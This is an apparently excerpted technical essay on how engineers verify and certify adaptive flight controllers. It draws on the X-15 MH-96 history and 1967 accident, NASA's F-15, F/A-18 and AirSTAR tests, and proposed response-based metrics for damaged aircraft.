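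If the tester looked only at the output, all three pairs would pass, but they are not equally safe. Suppose the acceleration is 1 and the second sensor reads 0.1 too high. The output should be 3. The first pair gives 3.2, the second still gives 3, and the third gives 2.3. The third pair passes every test in which both sensors work but produces by far the largest error when one is slightly off.

Sensor noise makes this worse, because in steady flight the small differences between the two sensors may be mostly noise. The weights can then drift among the many pairs that fit equally well, and the output error that would correct them is tiny.

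The requirement does not determine which weights are correct, so a faster computer would not find them. Jacklin concludes that nobody can know the correct weights and says this makes verification an "NP hard problem", but that term is for well-defined problems with no known fast solution method.

As a partial remedy, he suggests testing the learning algorithm separately on invented aircraft models with a single known solution. Engineers could then see how noise, added excitation or a rule for stopping learning affects the result. This would show that the basic algorithm works under ideal conditions, but it cannot verify a network that has more weights than its data can determine.

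Engineers usually connect the learning algorithm to the controller and judge the two together. This is reasonable, since the weights don't need to be right if the aircraft flies well. But, as with the constant command, flying one manoeuvre well doesn't show that the aircraft will fly the next one well.

### Proofs that assume the form of the equations

Jacklin argues that a stability proof, which covers all values of the gains at once, still needs a mathematical description of the aircraft at every flight condition of interest. If damage changes the values in that description, he writes, "nothing can be said about controller stability".

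This is true of the standard test he sets out, which uses a fixed matrix of known numbers, but it is too strong a claim for the adaptive controller derived above. The proof for that controller holds for any *a* and any positive *b*, so it remains valid if damage changes only these two numbers. But it assumes that the roll acceleration depends only on the roll rate and the aileron.

Suppose that damage to one wing makes the aircraft roll whenever it pitches. The equation for the roll rate then has an extra term, c·q, where *q* is the pitch rate and *c* is the strength of the new effect. The controller has no gain that could cancel it. The energy-like function V from the proof now changes at the rate

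dV/dt = −a_m·e² + c·e·q

The first term still reduces V, but the second can increase it. With a_m = 4, c = 2 and q = 1, V grows whenever the tracking error is between 0 and 0.5. The proof therefore no longer shows that the error goes to zero, or even that the gains stay bounded. The aircraft might still be flyable, but its designers would have to show that another way.

A designer who had foreseen this effect could have restored the proof by adding a third gain that multiplies the pitch rate. Designers can therefore prove stability without knowing the values of the coefficients, as long as they know which terms may appear in the equations.

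Jacklin makes a similar objection to barrier certificates, a method for showing that an aircraft that starts within a given set of conditions will not enter an unsafe region. The method needs polynomial equations for the aircraft and for the boundary of the unsafe region. He is also concerned that few people outside control theory understand stability proofs. The engineers and FAA officials who must approve a controller might therefore give a proof little weight, even if it is correct.

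For these reasons, Jacklin thinks stability proofs may never provide the assurance that certification requires, and he expects more from high-fidelity simulation. Wilkinson and colleagues see more promise in analysis, and recommend formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a design has a given property, because they consider the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis". Both proposals still require some knowledge of the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues, who also recommend simulation, acknowledge that their approach can explore the system's behaviour only "within the veracity of the mathematical description and the models".

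### Simulation as evidence

One practical reason to rely on simulation is that deliberately breaking an airliner's wing to test the controller would be unreasonable. Jacklin cites severe wing damage and a spacecraft orbiting an asteroid as cases where simulation is safer than testing in the real environment. He expects simulation to be a key part of any certification of adaptive controllers.

The developer would then have to show that the simulation is accurate enough not to miss important nonlinear effects. Jacklin compares this with the requirement that developers use approved software tools. The two cases differ because an engineer can check a compiler with programs whose correct results are known, but would need measurements from a damaged aircraft to check a simulation of one in the same way. Without such measurements, the evidence is circular, since it relies on a prediction of the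 aircraft's behavior, and the developer proposes an adaptive controller because nobody can predict that behavior.

A rough aircraft model is enough for finding mistakes in the code and weaknesses in the controller's design. If a controller loses control of any plausible simulated aircraft, there is good reason to redesign the controller, even if no real aircraft behaves in quite that way. Approving a controller because it passed in simulation requires much more confidence that the simulated aircraft resemble the real one.

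The customary limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by random simulation with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion simulated hours without a failure. The result would be meaningful only if the simulation included every effect that could cause a failure at such a low rate. Jacklin similarly objects that methods that assign probabilities to different aircraft behaviours can help engineers choose the most robust design, but that safety also requires stability in the extreme cases.

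This circularity is easier to avoid for an aircraft that is undamaged but poorly modelled, such as the drones Nguyen describes. Their makers can fly them without passengers, measure how they respond and correct the simulation. Similar flights of an airliner can show that its simulation is accurate for the intact aircraft, but not that it would stay accurate if the aircraft lost part of a wing.

### Can developers meet the existing guidance anyway?

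Jacklin reports that some developers believe they can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B for adaptive software with the methods they already use for ordinary software. He cites V. Santhanam's 2005 talk, *Can Adaptive Flight Control Software be Certified to DO-178B Level A?*, given at a NASA and FAA conference on software.

Jacklin replies that developers can write documents that state requirements and describe tests, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether these documents are good enough. The FAA makes that judgment with a designated engineering representative, an engineer who works out the certification process with the agency. They have little basis for judging a new adaptive flight controller because there is no approved one to compare it with.

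The requirement could be the adaptation law itself, so that the software must change k_x at the rate −γ·e·x, with a stated value of γ. A team could review, code and test this precise requirement to Level A. But if γ is too large for the aircraft's real delay, the aircraft may oscillate even though the software meets its requirement. Santhanam's position is therefore defensible for the software alone. The system engineers still have to justify the law and the value of γ, and Jacklin's objection applies to that work.

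Wilkinson and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that the main problem is developing correct and complete requirements for the system, and they see no need for major changes to the regulatory framework. But they consider DO-178B inadequate by itself and recommend DO-178C because its supplements give developers more scope to replace tests with analysis.

Wilkinson and colleagues worked through the objectives of DO-178C for an example flight controller that uses newly learned parameters only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure. They found that conforming to coding standards might be no harder than usual, but that it would be harder to predict test results, show that the software had no unintended functions, and establish the most memory and computing time it might need. Their list is incomplete because they ran out of resources before they could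 decide about some objectives.

The analysis may also be older than its 2016 publication date suggests, because three of its four authors had already written a report for NASA on the subject (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013, *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems*).

Jacklin's point about precedent would apply to any new technology, and a first approval would partly address it. Rushby argues more generally that standards such as DO-178B are effective in conservative fields, where they can draw on experience with earlier systems, and probably less effective where technology changes faster than experience accumulates. Experience with adaptive flight control has accumulated slowly, and ten years after Jacklin's paper, Nguyen still included "Certification Gaps" in the outline of a talk on the subject. Even after a first approval, engineers could not simply copy its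 thresholds to another aircraft, because gains that are safe for one may be unsafe for the other.

### What adaptation adds to a poor model

Most of these problems would also affect a fixed controller. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, its design depends on prior knowledge of the aircraft too, and a simulation of a damaged aircraft is equally hard to check with either type of controller.

Test results can remain valid for longer with a fixed controller than with an adaptive one. Suppose engineers do not know *b*, but they fly the aircraft with a fixed controller and find that it rolls as it should. That result still applies on the next flight if the aircraft is undamaged and has the same speed and loading, because the controller is the same. With an adaptive controller, the result applies only to the gains it had during the test, and these may have changed by the next flight even if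 the aircraft has not.

Ordinary controllers may also store information from the past, such as the accumulated error used to remove a steady offset. In a linear controller, the size of that error does not affect whether the loop is stable. A learned gain does affect stability, because it determines how strongly the controller reacts. This is also why Jacklin warns that a malfunctioning adaptive controller could make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly.

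A frozen neural network is an intermediate case. Many sets of weights may fit its training data equally well, but the aircraft flies with only one, and engineers can test that set for as long as they like.

A good model would remove only some of the difficulties for an adaptive controller. Engineers could calculate which gains are stable and simulate any flight they chose. They would still have to decide which flights to simulate, and sensors that duplicate each other would still leave the weights undetermined.

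Engineers can state the limits of a fixed controller. In the worked example, the lower limit of 0.4 on *b* can go into a requirement, and anyone can check the calculation. The proof for the adaptive controller gives no comparable limit once the loop has noise and delay.

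## What criteria have flight programmes used, and what happened?

Without a calculated limit, flight programmes needed other grounds for deciding that an adaptive controller was fit to fly. NASA documented in detail how it did this for the X-15, a single-seat rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and it then flew for some 12 minutes, reaching more than six times the speed of sound and heights above 350,000 feet. Two of the three X-15s had conventional dampers, which oppose unwanted rotation, with gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

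NASA had a detailed model of the X-15's aerodynamics from measurements and calculations. The aircraft was still hard to control because its response to the controls changed so much within one flight. At the top of the climb the control surfaces had almost no air to work against, and during re-entry they quickly became effective again. The US Air Force, which paid for the MH-96, wanted to know whether a controller could keep up with such changes without measuring airspeed or air pressure.

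### How the MH-96 set its gain

Like later adaptive controllers, the MH-96 compared the aircraft's measured rotation with that of a reference model. The model covered 63% of the distance to a new command in half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the two rotations by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. It adjusted the gain by a much simpler rule than the adaptation law derived earlier, raising it until the loop was on the verge of instability and trying to hold it there.

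To find that point, a filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable. This frequency was above that of the aircraft's own motions and below the lowest frequency of its structural vibrations. A device called the gain changer raised the gain when the oscillations were smaller than a preset amplitude and lowered it when they were larger.

The invented roll example shows why this works. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, that loop starts to oscillate at a gain of about 1.7 when *b* is 10 and about 0.43 when *b* is 40, so the gain multiplied by *b* is about 17 in both cases. A controller that finds the edge of instability therefore has a suitable gain for the current control effect without estimating *b*.

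The disadvantage is that the aircraft always flies close to that edge. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the aim as a "minimum (nearly zero) gain margin". The MH-96 could not have met the later military minimum of 6 dB, and safety depended on the gain changer lowering the gain whenever necessary.

### What NASA checked before and during the first flights

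The MH-96 had to meet a performance specification. Engineers tried a prototype on an F-101 fighter and then connected the system to a ground simulator with a full-size working copy of the X-15's cockpit, cables, actuators and control surfaces. A computer calculated the aircraft's motion, so pilots could simulate complete missions from launch to landing. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes several problems that did not appear until the simulator tests.

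The X-15's control linkages had much more play than the F-101's. The play absorbed small movements, so the gain changer had no oscillation to react to, and the gain drifted above its critical value. When a larger disturbance took up the play, the pilot's stick shook. Engineers limited the speed of the servos that drive the surface actuators to about the actuators' own speed, and made the gain fall faster.

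The conventional damper had also made the tail surfaces resonate on an earlier flight, even though its gains were lower. The MH-96 therefore needed a filter to block signals at the resonant frequency, but the filter added so much lag that the loop began to oscillate at other frequencies. NASA found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain. These gain limits were a criterion for the adaptation itself, and engineers set them by experiment on one aircraft.

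Simulator tests also revealed a danger that NASA did not remove. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. The simulated aircraft followed the reference model well after a small roll command, but after a large one the surfaces reached this limit, and the aircraft deviated noticeably from the model and slipped sideways. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, a large pitch command could use up all their movement and leave none for roll.

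The first seven flights, beginning on 20 December 1961, served as acceptance tests. Engineers corrected every known or suspected deficiency before the fifth flight, and the last three showed that the system met its contract. According to NASA, the system satisfied every requirement in its performance specification.

### What 65 flights showed

Nine pilots then flew the X-15-3 with the MH-96 on 58 more flights. The system was reliable, with only two persistent failures, each in a single axis. It also tolerated changes to the aircraft. The X-15-3's handling was unaffected when it flew, at various times, with pods on its wing tips, a distorted tail surface from another aircraft, and half an inch of experimental heat-resistant coating on one side of the tail.

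In the simulator, engineers varied two of the X-15's aerodynamic coefficients until pilots could no longer fly it without assistance. The aircraft still handled acceptably when the MH-96 was working near its critical gain. NASA concluded that designers could produce a satisfactory system without knowing the aerodynamics accurately in advance.

This result is encouraging for aircraft without good models, but in flight the MH-96 did not operate near its critical gain most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's own movements all produced some oscillation at the frequency the filter let through. The gain changer responded to this oscillation as it would to approaching instability, by lowering the gain. Pilots usually did not notice, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum gain.

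A lower gain was therefore mostly harmless, but the gain could become too high. When a large signal saturated the electronics, it hid the small oscillation that should have brought the gain down. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available movement of the tail. In the case it shows in detail, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch along with some roll, but the pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the critical value for that flight condition.

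Pilots rated the handling of the X-15 with the adaptive MH-96 about the same as that of the fixed-gain X-15s, except when the air was thin. The conventional damper's damping ratio varied but stayed above 0.3, while the MH-96 held it at about 0.5, and pilots could not tell the difference. During re-entry the adaptive system was clearly better, because its higher gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened. Thompson and Welsh nevertheless doubted that it was worth the complexity. A conventional system had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and designers could add a few scheduled gains if one fixed gain was not enough. They were worried because some operational aircraft had adaptive controllers by then.

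### The flight of 15 November 1967

The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight with the MH-96, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The sequence began one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, when the motor driving an experiment's probe in a wing-tip pod started to arc and put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems. The noise lasted almost three minutes. It contained oscillations at the critical frequency, so the gain changer repeatedly lowered the gain.

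This would have mattered little in thicker air, but the MH-96 also used its average gain to control when to switch on the small rockets that turn the aircraft where control surfaces are useless. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the system armed the rockets at 90% of maximum gain and disarmed them at 60%. Noise held the gain down, so the rockets stayed off for most of the time the X-15-3 was above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication of this. Engineers had seen a similar effect on the simulator, where a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to turn off the rockets. They had filtered the pilot's commands and made the system ignore short dips in gain, but these changes did not protect it against three minutes of noise.

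Adams then switched to a second stick that fired the rockets directly. He apparently misread his attitude indicator, which he had set to a special mode for one of the experiments, and turned the nose steadily away from the direction of flight. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was sideways to its path and entered a spin. About ten seconds later, it was turning at more than 20 degrees per second, which triggered a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope. The circuit shut off the yaw damper, although the gyroscope was working correctly. American Airlines Flight 903 had a similar problem 30 years later.

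The X-15-3 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive. During the spin, large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the oscillation that normally reduced the gain, so the gain had risen to its maximum. It should have fallen quickly as the air thickened, but it did not. The tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their maximum rate, with each full cycle taking about a second and a half. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after this swinging started.

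### What the investigators concluded

According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*, the accident board found that technical problems had added greatly to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed. The board recommended a heading display in the control room and screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Neither measure would have changed how the controller set its gain.

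Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, later gave more weight to the equipment and its management. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments, and they consider the role of vertigo speculative. They name two causes. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment, because nobody considered it critical to flight, and the aircraft and ground control failed to warn Adams of the problem. Ground staff saw the telemetry become erratic and heard him report two warning lights and the loss of his dampers, but 36 seconds before he reported the spin they told him he was in "real good shape". They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it in time.

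They also conclude that the adaptive controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The controller was known to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he changed sticks, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. A summary published by NASA (2015) similarly identifies the electrical fault as the initiating event and the control system as a contributor.

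Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have avoided the final loss of control. They still hold the adaptive system partly responsible because it was meant to work despite such imperfections. They write that the system functioned as designed, but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. In other words, the system had passed verification, but its requirements were incomplete. A better aerodynamic model would not have supplied the missing requirement, which concerned electrical noise, actuator speed and the use of the gain to control the rockets.

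### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the X-15?

In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky argue that it would have. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and made the right-hand tail surface suddenly lose 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the gain began to oscillate.

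They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller derived from modern stability theory, which adds adaptive corrections to a conventional baseline. The new controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits and does not adapt to that part, so saturation cannot disrupt its adaptation as it did the MH-96's. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

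The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The new controller's equations represent an unknown fault as a loss of control effectiveness, and the simulation introduced exactly that fault. On the real flight, according to Thompson and Welsh, noise lowered the gains and switched off the rockets. The surfaces still worked. The simulation could not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin, and Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that it probably became inaccurate soon after the dive began. Their description of the actuators limits how far the surfaces can move but mentions no limit on how fast, although the speed limit sustained the real oscillation.

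They also worked from the radio transcript because they believed no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gain and tail position from that flight. The three authors returned to the subject in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

The comparison is good evidence that theory had improved since the 1960s, at least for damaged control surfaces. It doesn't show that designers could do without a model, because the new controller's baseline uses a schedule of gains calculated from the X-15's equations of motion at many flight conditions.

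### Artificial failures on the F-15 and F/A-18

NASA's later tests used piloted fighters that engineers already understood well, with the unknown behaviour introduced artificially. On a modified F-15, a neural network added corrections to a conventional controller. Jacklin and colleagues say it was meant to help the pilot after damage or a control-surface failure. For the test, software held one stabilator (half of the movable horizontal tail) at a fixed angle, as if it had jammed. The pilot could end the simulated failure and return to the aircraft's normal controller at any time.

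Pilots tried to hold formation with the network's corrections on and off. The corrections generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's control inputs arrive late and reinforce the motion. Nguyen cites these oscillations as an example of how people and adaptive controllers can interact unpredictably. The pilot also adapts to the aircraft, so two learning processes operate in the same loop, and the stability proof in the worked example covers only the controller's.

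NASA also tried checking the network during operation. The Confidence Tool, which Jacklin describes, estimates how well the network is working from the variance of its weights, without knowing the correct weights. In his example, with the left stabilator failed at 2 degrees, confidence was high and the control errors were small. This is consistent with a useful tool, but one case cannot show that confidence would be low if the network had learned something wrong. In the earlier example of the two accelerometers, even the riskiest pair of weights could have been steady, and so could have received a high confidence value.

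NASA then tested simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18, starting in late 2010. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, another used a more elaborate adaptation law, and a third had an extra parameter in each axis. Two pilots compared them with a fixed controller while software made the aircraft less stable or coupled its pitch and roll. With so few parameters, engineers can plot everything the controller has learned on one chart, which is impossible for a network with dozens of weights. Nguyen later recommended using as few adaptive parameters as possible to make verification easier.

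NASA also used the F/A-18 to test an adaptive controller it was developing for its Space Launch System rocket. NASA says it commissioned a new analysis of the X-15 accident during that work.

### L1 control on a subscale airliner

NASA's AirSTAR programme could take greater risks because nobody was aboard its aircraft, a small dynamically scaled model of an airliner that a pilot flew by radio from the ground. One purpose was to explore angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) that are too high to try with an airliner and at which wind-tunnel data may be unreliable.

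*L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, by Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, describes the L1 controller for this aircraft and a pilot's evaluation of it in a high-fidelity simulator. An L1 controller estimates unexpected forces and moments quickly, but filters out rapid changes in its corrections before they reach the control surfaces. Designers can therefore speed up the learning without making the surfaces move faster, and choose the filter to give the loop the margins they want. For AirSTAR, the team chose filters that gave the loop at least 6 dB of gain margin and let it tolerate at least 100 milliseconds of extra delay.

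Both criteria apply to the controller and would be familiar to conventional engineers. However, the designers calculated them from a linear model of the aircraft at 80 knots and 1,000 feet, so the margins apply only to that model. The simulator showed how well the design worked in other flight conditions.

The designers also required the adaptation to keep the aircraft within the range of angles of attack and sideslip for which accurate models existed. Outside that range, they write, nobody could guarantee that the aircraft was controllable at all, so it would be unreasonable to rely on the controller. Their requirement therefore does not cover what the controller should do there. They considered the first two or three seconds after a failure decisive.

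In one simulator task, the pilot had to reach an angle of attack of 8 degrees within a second and hold it for two seconds. Staying within 1 degree counted as desired performance, and within 2 degrees as adequate. Engineers made the task harder by using part of the elevator to reduce the aircraft's natural pitch stability, which also left less of it for the controller to use. The pilot rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1.

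| Loss of natural pitch stability | L1 controller | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 50% | Level 1 | Rating 4 |
| 75% | Level 1 | Rating 5 |
| 100% | Rating 4, with some oscillation | Prone to pilot-induced oscillation, close to uncontrollable |

With the L1 controller, handling worsened gradually, and the pilot found the aircraft predictable throughout. The result is useful for writing requirements because the fault, task and tolerance are stated, so another team could repeat the test. However, it is limited because the pilot had no practice and did not repeat the tasks, and Xargay and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

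In other simulated tasks, the pilot captured angles of attack of up to 26 degrees with the same tolerances. This took the aircraft through the range between 12 and 18 degrees, where it pitches up by itself without a controller. The handling stayed close to normal, apart from small oscillations at 20 degrees after a fast approach. But the simulator's aerodynamics were uncertain at such angles, and one reason for flying the real aircraft was to find out how it behaved there. NASA later flew the L1 controller on the subscale aircraft in 2010 and 2011.

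Xargay and colleagues contrast their approach with adaptive controllers that the Air Force and Boeing flew in the late 1990s. The designers of those controllers scheduled the adaptive gains and relied heavily on many random simulations. Xargay and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of adaptation, which was supposed to replace schedules. They use one set of filters throughout, although they schedule the desired response at high speeds and high angles of attack.

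### Guided bombs

Boeing's adaptive autopilot for the Joint Direct Attack Munition reached production partly because a bomb can be allowed to fail far more often than an airliner. Suppose a customer accepts a control failure in one bomb out of a hundred, and each bomb falls for a minute. That is 0.6 failures per flight hour, 600 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner. About 300 drops without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the bomb meets its limit, while an airliner would need three billion flight hours without a failure.

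A bomb also avoids the problem of a long learning history, because it flies once, starts from gains its designers chose, and adapts for at most a minute. Engineers can simulate that minute many times with different winds, release speeds and aerodynamic errors. They still need to know how large the errors might be, and a bomb that goes out of control can kill people if it leaves the range or falls near friendly troops. Military authorities therefore manage much of the risk by controlling where and when crews release the weapon.

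### Controllers that learned before flight

Recent tests of machine-learning agents have a different aim from the tests of adaptive controllers. The aircraft is intact and has a good model, and the agent has learned from simulated flights to make a combat pilot's decisions.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 with a computer that can make it fly like other aircraft. In December 2022, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA began flying it with agents that had learned air combat partly through reinforcement learning, and they had made 21 test flights by September 2023. In some of these flights it flew against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could take over but did not have to during the dogfights. The agents had to observe a minimum distance and other limits that human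 pilots follow in training. These limits are criteria on the flight path and can be checked from recorded positions.

Over the same flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 5,000 per flight. Testing changes this quickly was a considerable achievement, but it makes the flights harder to combine as evidence, because a success in January was not necessarily evidence about the version that flew in September.

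In Sweden, the aircraft manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent on a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and advised the pilot when to fire. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board each time.

Centaur chose the manoeuvres, while the Gripen's existing flight controller moved the control surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. A poor decision could lose the simulated fight without making the aircraft unflyable. The tests therefore provide considerable evidence about whether a learned agent can use a well-understood aircraft, but little about whether a learned controller can fly one that nobody has modelled.

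### What a flight-test clearance covers

In these programmes, few criteria applied to the adaptation itself. The MH-96 had a minimum and a maximum gain, and the L1 controller had its two margins. Most of the other conditions concerned the task, the region in which the aircraft could fly, or the failures that engineers were allowed to simulate. This is sensible for an experiment, because a crew can switch off an artificial failure and a test range can contain a crash. Much of the safety therefore came from outside the controller.

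A safety pilot protects against a bad controller only if the pilot has time to recognise the problem and something to switch to. Adams could have lowered the X-15's gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was too high, and he had 17 seconds in a violently oscillating aircraft. If a damaged airliner has no second controller suited to the damage, switching off the adaptation might leave the crew unable to fly it.

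Test programmes also accumulate too few flight hours to demonstrate the reliability that routine service requires. The X-15-3 made 65 flights with the MH-96, averaging 12 minutes each, for a total of 13 hours. Even if all had ended safely, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the loss rate was below about one per four flight hours. Thompson and Welsh attribute the system's good reliability partly to excellent maintenance and technical support, which an operator with hundreds of aircraft may not be able to match. According to Nguyen, no authority had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace fifty years after the accident.

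A clearance also applies to the aircraft as it was when engineers cleared it. On its last flight, the X-15-3 had a flight plan and equipment much like those of its previous two flights, except that the probe in its wing-tip pod had never run at high altitude before.

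## Can criteria be set on the aircraft's response instead of on the controller?

Engineers could write a whole specification as limits on the aircraft's response, without mentioning the controller's gains. They would not have to decide which learned values are correct, and they could apply the same limits to adaptive and fixed controllers. In the AirSTAR simulator, for example, a pilot tried to hold an angle of attack within 1 degree and did not need to know what the L1 controller had learned.

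In *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* (2009), NASA researchers Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues proposed measures that compare the aircraft's motion and control movements with those of a reference model. They called the measures preliminary and hoped other researchers would help turn them into acceptance criteria.

### Measuring the response

Two of the measures concern the tracking error, the difference between the aircraft's motion *x* and the reference *x_m*. For the one-variable aircraft, over a test that starts when the fault occurs, they are

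peak error = max|x − x_m| / max|x_m|

total error = √( ∫(x − x_m)² dt / ∫x_m² dt )

The peak error is the aircraft's largest deviation from the reference. The total error also depends on how long the deviation lasts, so it picks up small oscillations that persist. For example, before dividing by the size of the reference, an error of 1 that lasts a tenth of a second gives a peak of 1 and a total of 0.32, while an error of 0.2 that lasts ten seconds gives a peak of 0.2 and a total of 0.63.

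Overshoot and settling time are older measures. Overshoot is how far the response goes past the command, as a fraction of the command. Settling time is how long the response takes to come within a stated tolerance, say 5%, and stay there. It is hard to confirm that an adaptive controller's response will stay there, because the controller can start to oscillate again after a quiet period. Stepanyan and colleagues note that engineers may not know the settling time until the run ends, so a requirement also has to state how long the test lasts.

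An aircraft can follow its reference closely while its control surfaces swing back and forth. Stepanyan and colleagues therefore apply the same two formulas to the control signal, comparing it with the signal from an ideal controller that is designed with exact knowledge of the aircraft and stays within the actuator limits. Other measures cover the largest vertical and sideways accelerations, which load the structure, and unwanted rolling or yawing when the pilot commands only pitch.

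The measures were tested on a simulated airliner that had lost the outer 26% of its left wing. It had to recover, fly level, turn, fly level again and descend. The table shows the results for a slower and a faster adaptive controller, with and without an added delay of 0.07 seconds.

| Measure | Adaptation gain 50 | Adaptation gain 200 | Gain 50, added delay | Gain 200, added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
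| Peak error in rotation | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Total error in rotation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Peak control difference | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Total control difference | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Further delay tolerated | 0.199 s | 0.090 s | 0.129 s | 0.020 s |

Faster adaptation increased the peak error instead of reducing it as expected, possibly because the controllers started with all their adaptive parameters at zero. With the added delay, the faster-adapting controller had the smaller total error but was only 0.02 seconds short of the longest delay it could tolerate.

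Stepanyan and colleagues do not propose limits for these measures, and without limits the numbers cannot be used to pass or fail a controller. A maximum peak error of 0.4 would accept only the slower controller without the delay, while a maximum of 0.5 would accept all four cases. The measures are still useful for comparing controllers. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues tuned seven adaptive designs to common measures and requirements before testing how sensitive each was to delay, flight condition and errors in the model.

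### Limits that a damaged aircraft cannot meet

For a healthy aircraft, engineers can base the limits on what pilots have found acceptable in similar aircraft. A damaged aircraft may be physically unable to meet those limits. In the worked example, the reference model covers 63% of the distance to a new command in a quarter of a second. Suppose damage reduces *b* from 2 to 0.5 and the control surface can deflect no further than 3. After a command of 1, the aircraft falls 22% behind the reference even if the surface moves to full deflection immediately and stays there, so no controller could keep the peak error within 10%.

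A slower reference model would be fairer. If the reference took two thirds of a second to cover the same 63%, a controller with the ideal gains could follow it exactly. The surface would start at the stop but never have to go beyond it. But calculating this requires knowing that *b* is 0.5.

Stepanyan and colleagues solve the problem the same way, with a separate "off-nominal" reference model for each kind of damage. The damage includes six sizes of wing-tip loss, from 4% to 55% of the wing's length, and similar losses from the tail. Damage can also change the steady attitude. After the 26% wing-tip loss, the simulated airliner flies straight with about 3 degrees of bank, so a controller flying it correctly would fail a requirement to keep the wings within 1 degree of level. Turning away from the damaged wing is also harder than turning towards it, and some turns may be impossible.

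The measures that Stepanyan and colleagues describe as independent of the aircraft model still need a reference, which they construct from the "exact aerodynamic and mass properties" of the damaged aircraft. Given that reference, anyone with a recording of the flight can calculate the tracking error. In a simulation, engineers know the damaged aircraft's properties because they chose the damage. For damage that nobody has modelled, they have no reachable reference to compare the flight with.

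A requirement can avoid this by stating an outcome that matters whatever the damage, for example that the aircraft stays within its structural limits and reaches a runway. Such a requirement is less precise, and a failed test does not show whether the controller was poor or nobody could have saved the aircraft.

### Pilot ratings

Cooper-Harper ratings, like those from the AirSTAR simulator, are another way to grade performance, and they also account for the pilot's workload. Ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2, which means the pilot can achieve adequate performance but the deficiencies call for improvement. Ratings of 7 to 9 are Level 3, which means the pilot can control the aircraft but cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload.

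Lecture slides by Hovakimyan give an example from AirSTAR in which a subscale aircraft approached the runway from 90 feet to one side and 100 feet up, and the pilot had to correct the offset and land. Desired performance meant touching down in a box 164 feet long and 12 feet wide without banking more than 10 degrees. Adequate performance allowed a box about twice as long and twice as wide, and up to 20 degrees of bank. With the L1 controller, the intact aircraft was rated 3. The rating worsened to 5 when engineers removed the aircraft's natural pitch stability and to 7 when they made it unstable. With the stick connected directly to the surfaces, the ratings were 4 for the intact aircraft and 10 without natural pitch stability.

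A graded requirement could follow the same pattern, with Level 1 for the intact aircraft, Level 2 after a moderate loss of stability, and at least a controllable aircraft after a severe one. The runway and the landing box stay the same, so nobody has to calculate a new reference model for each fault. Whoever writes the requirement still has to define which faults count as moderate.

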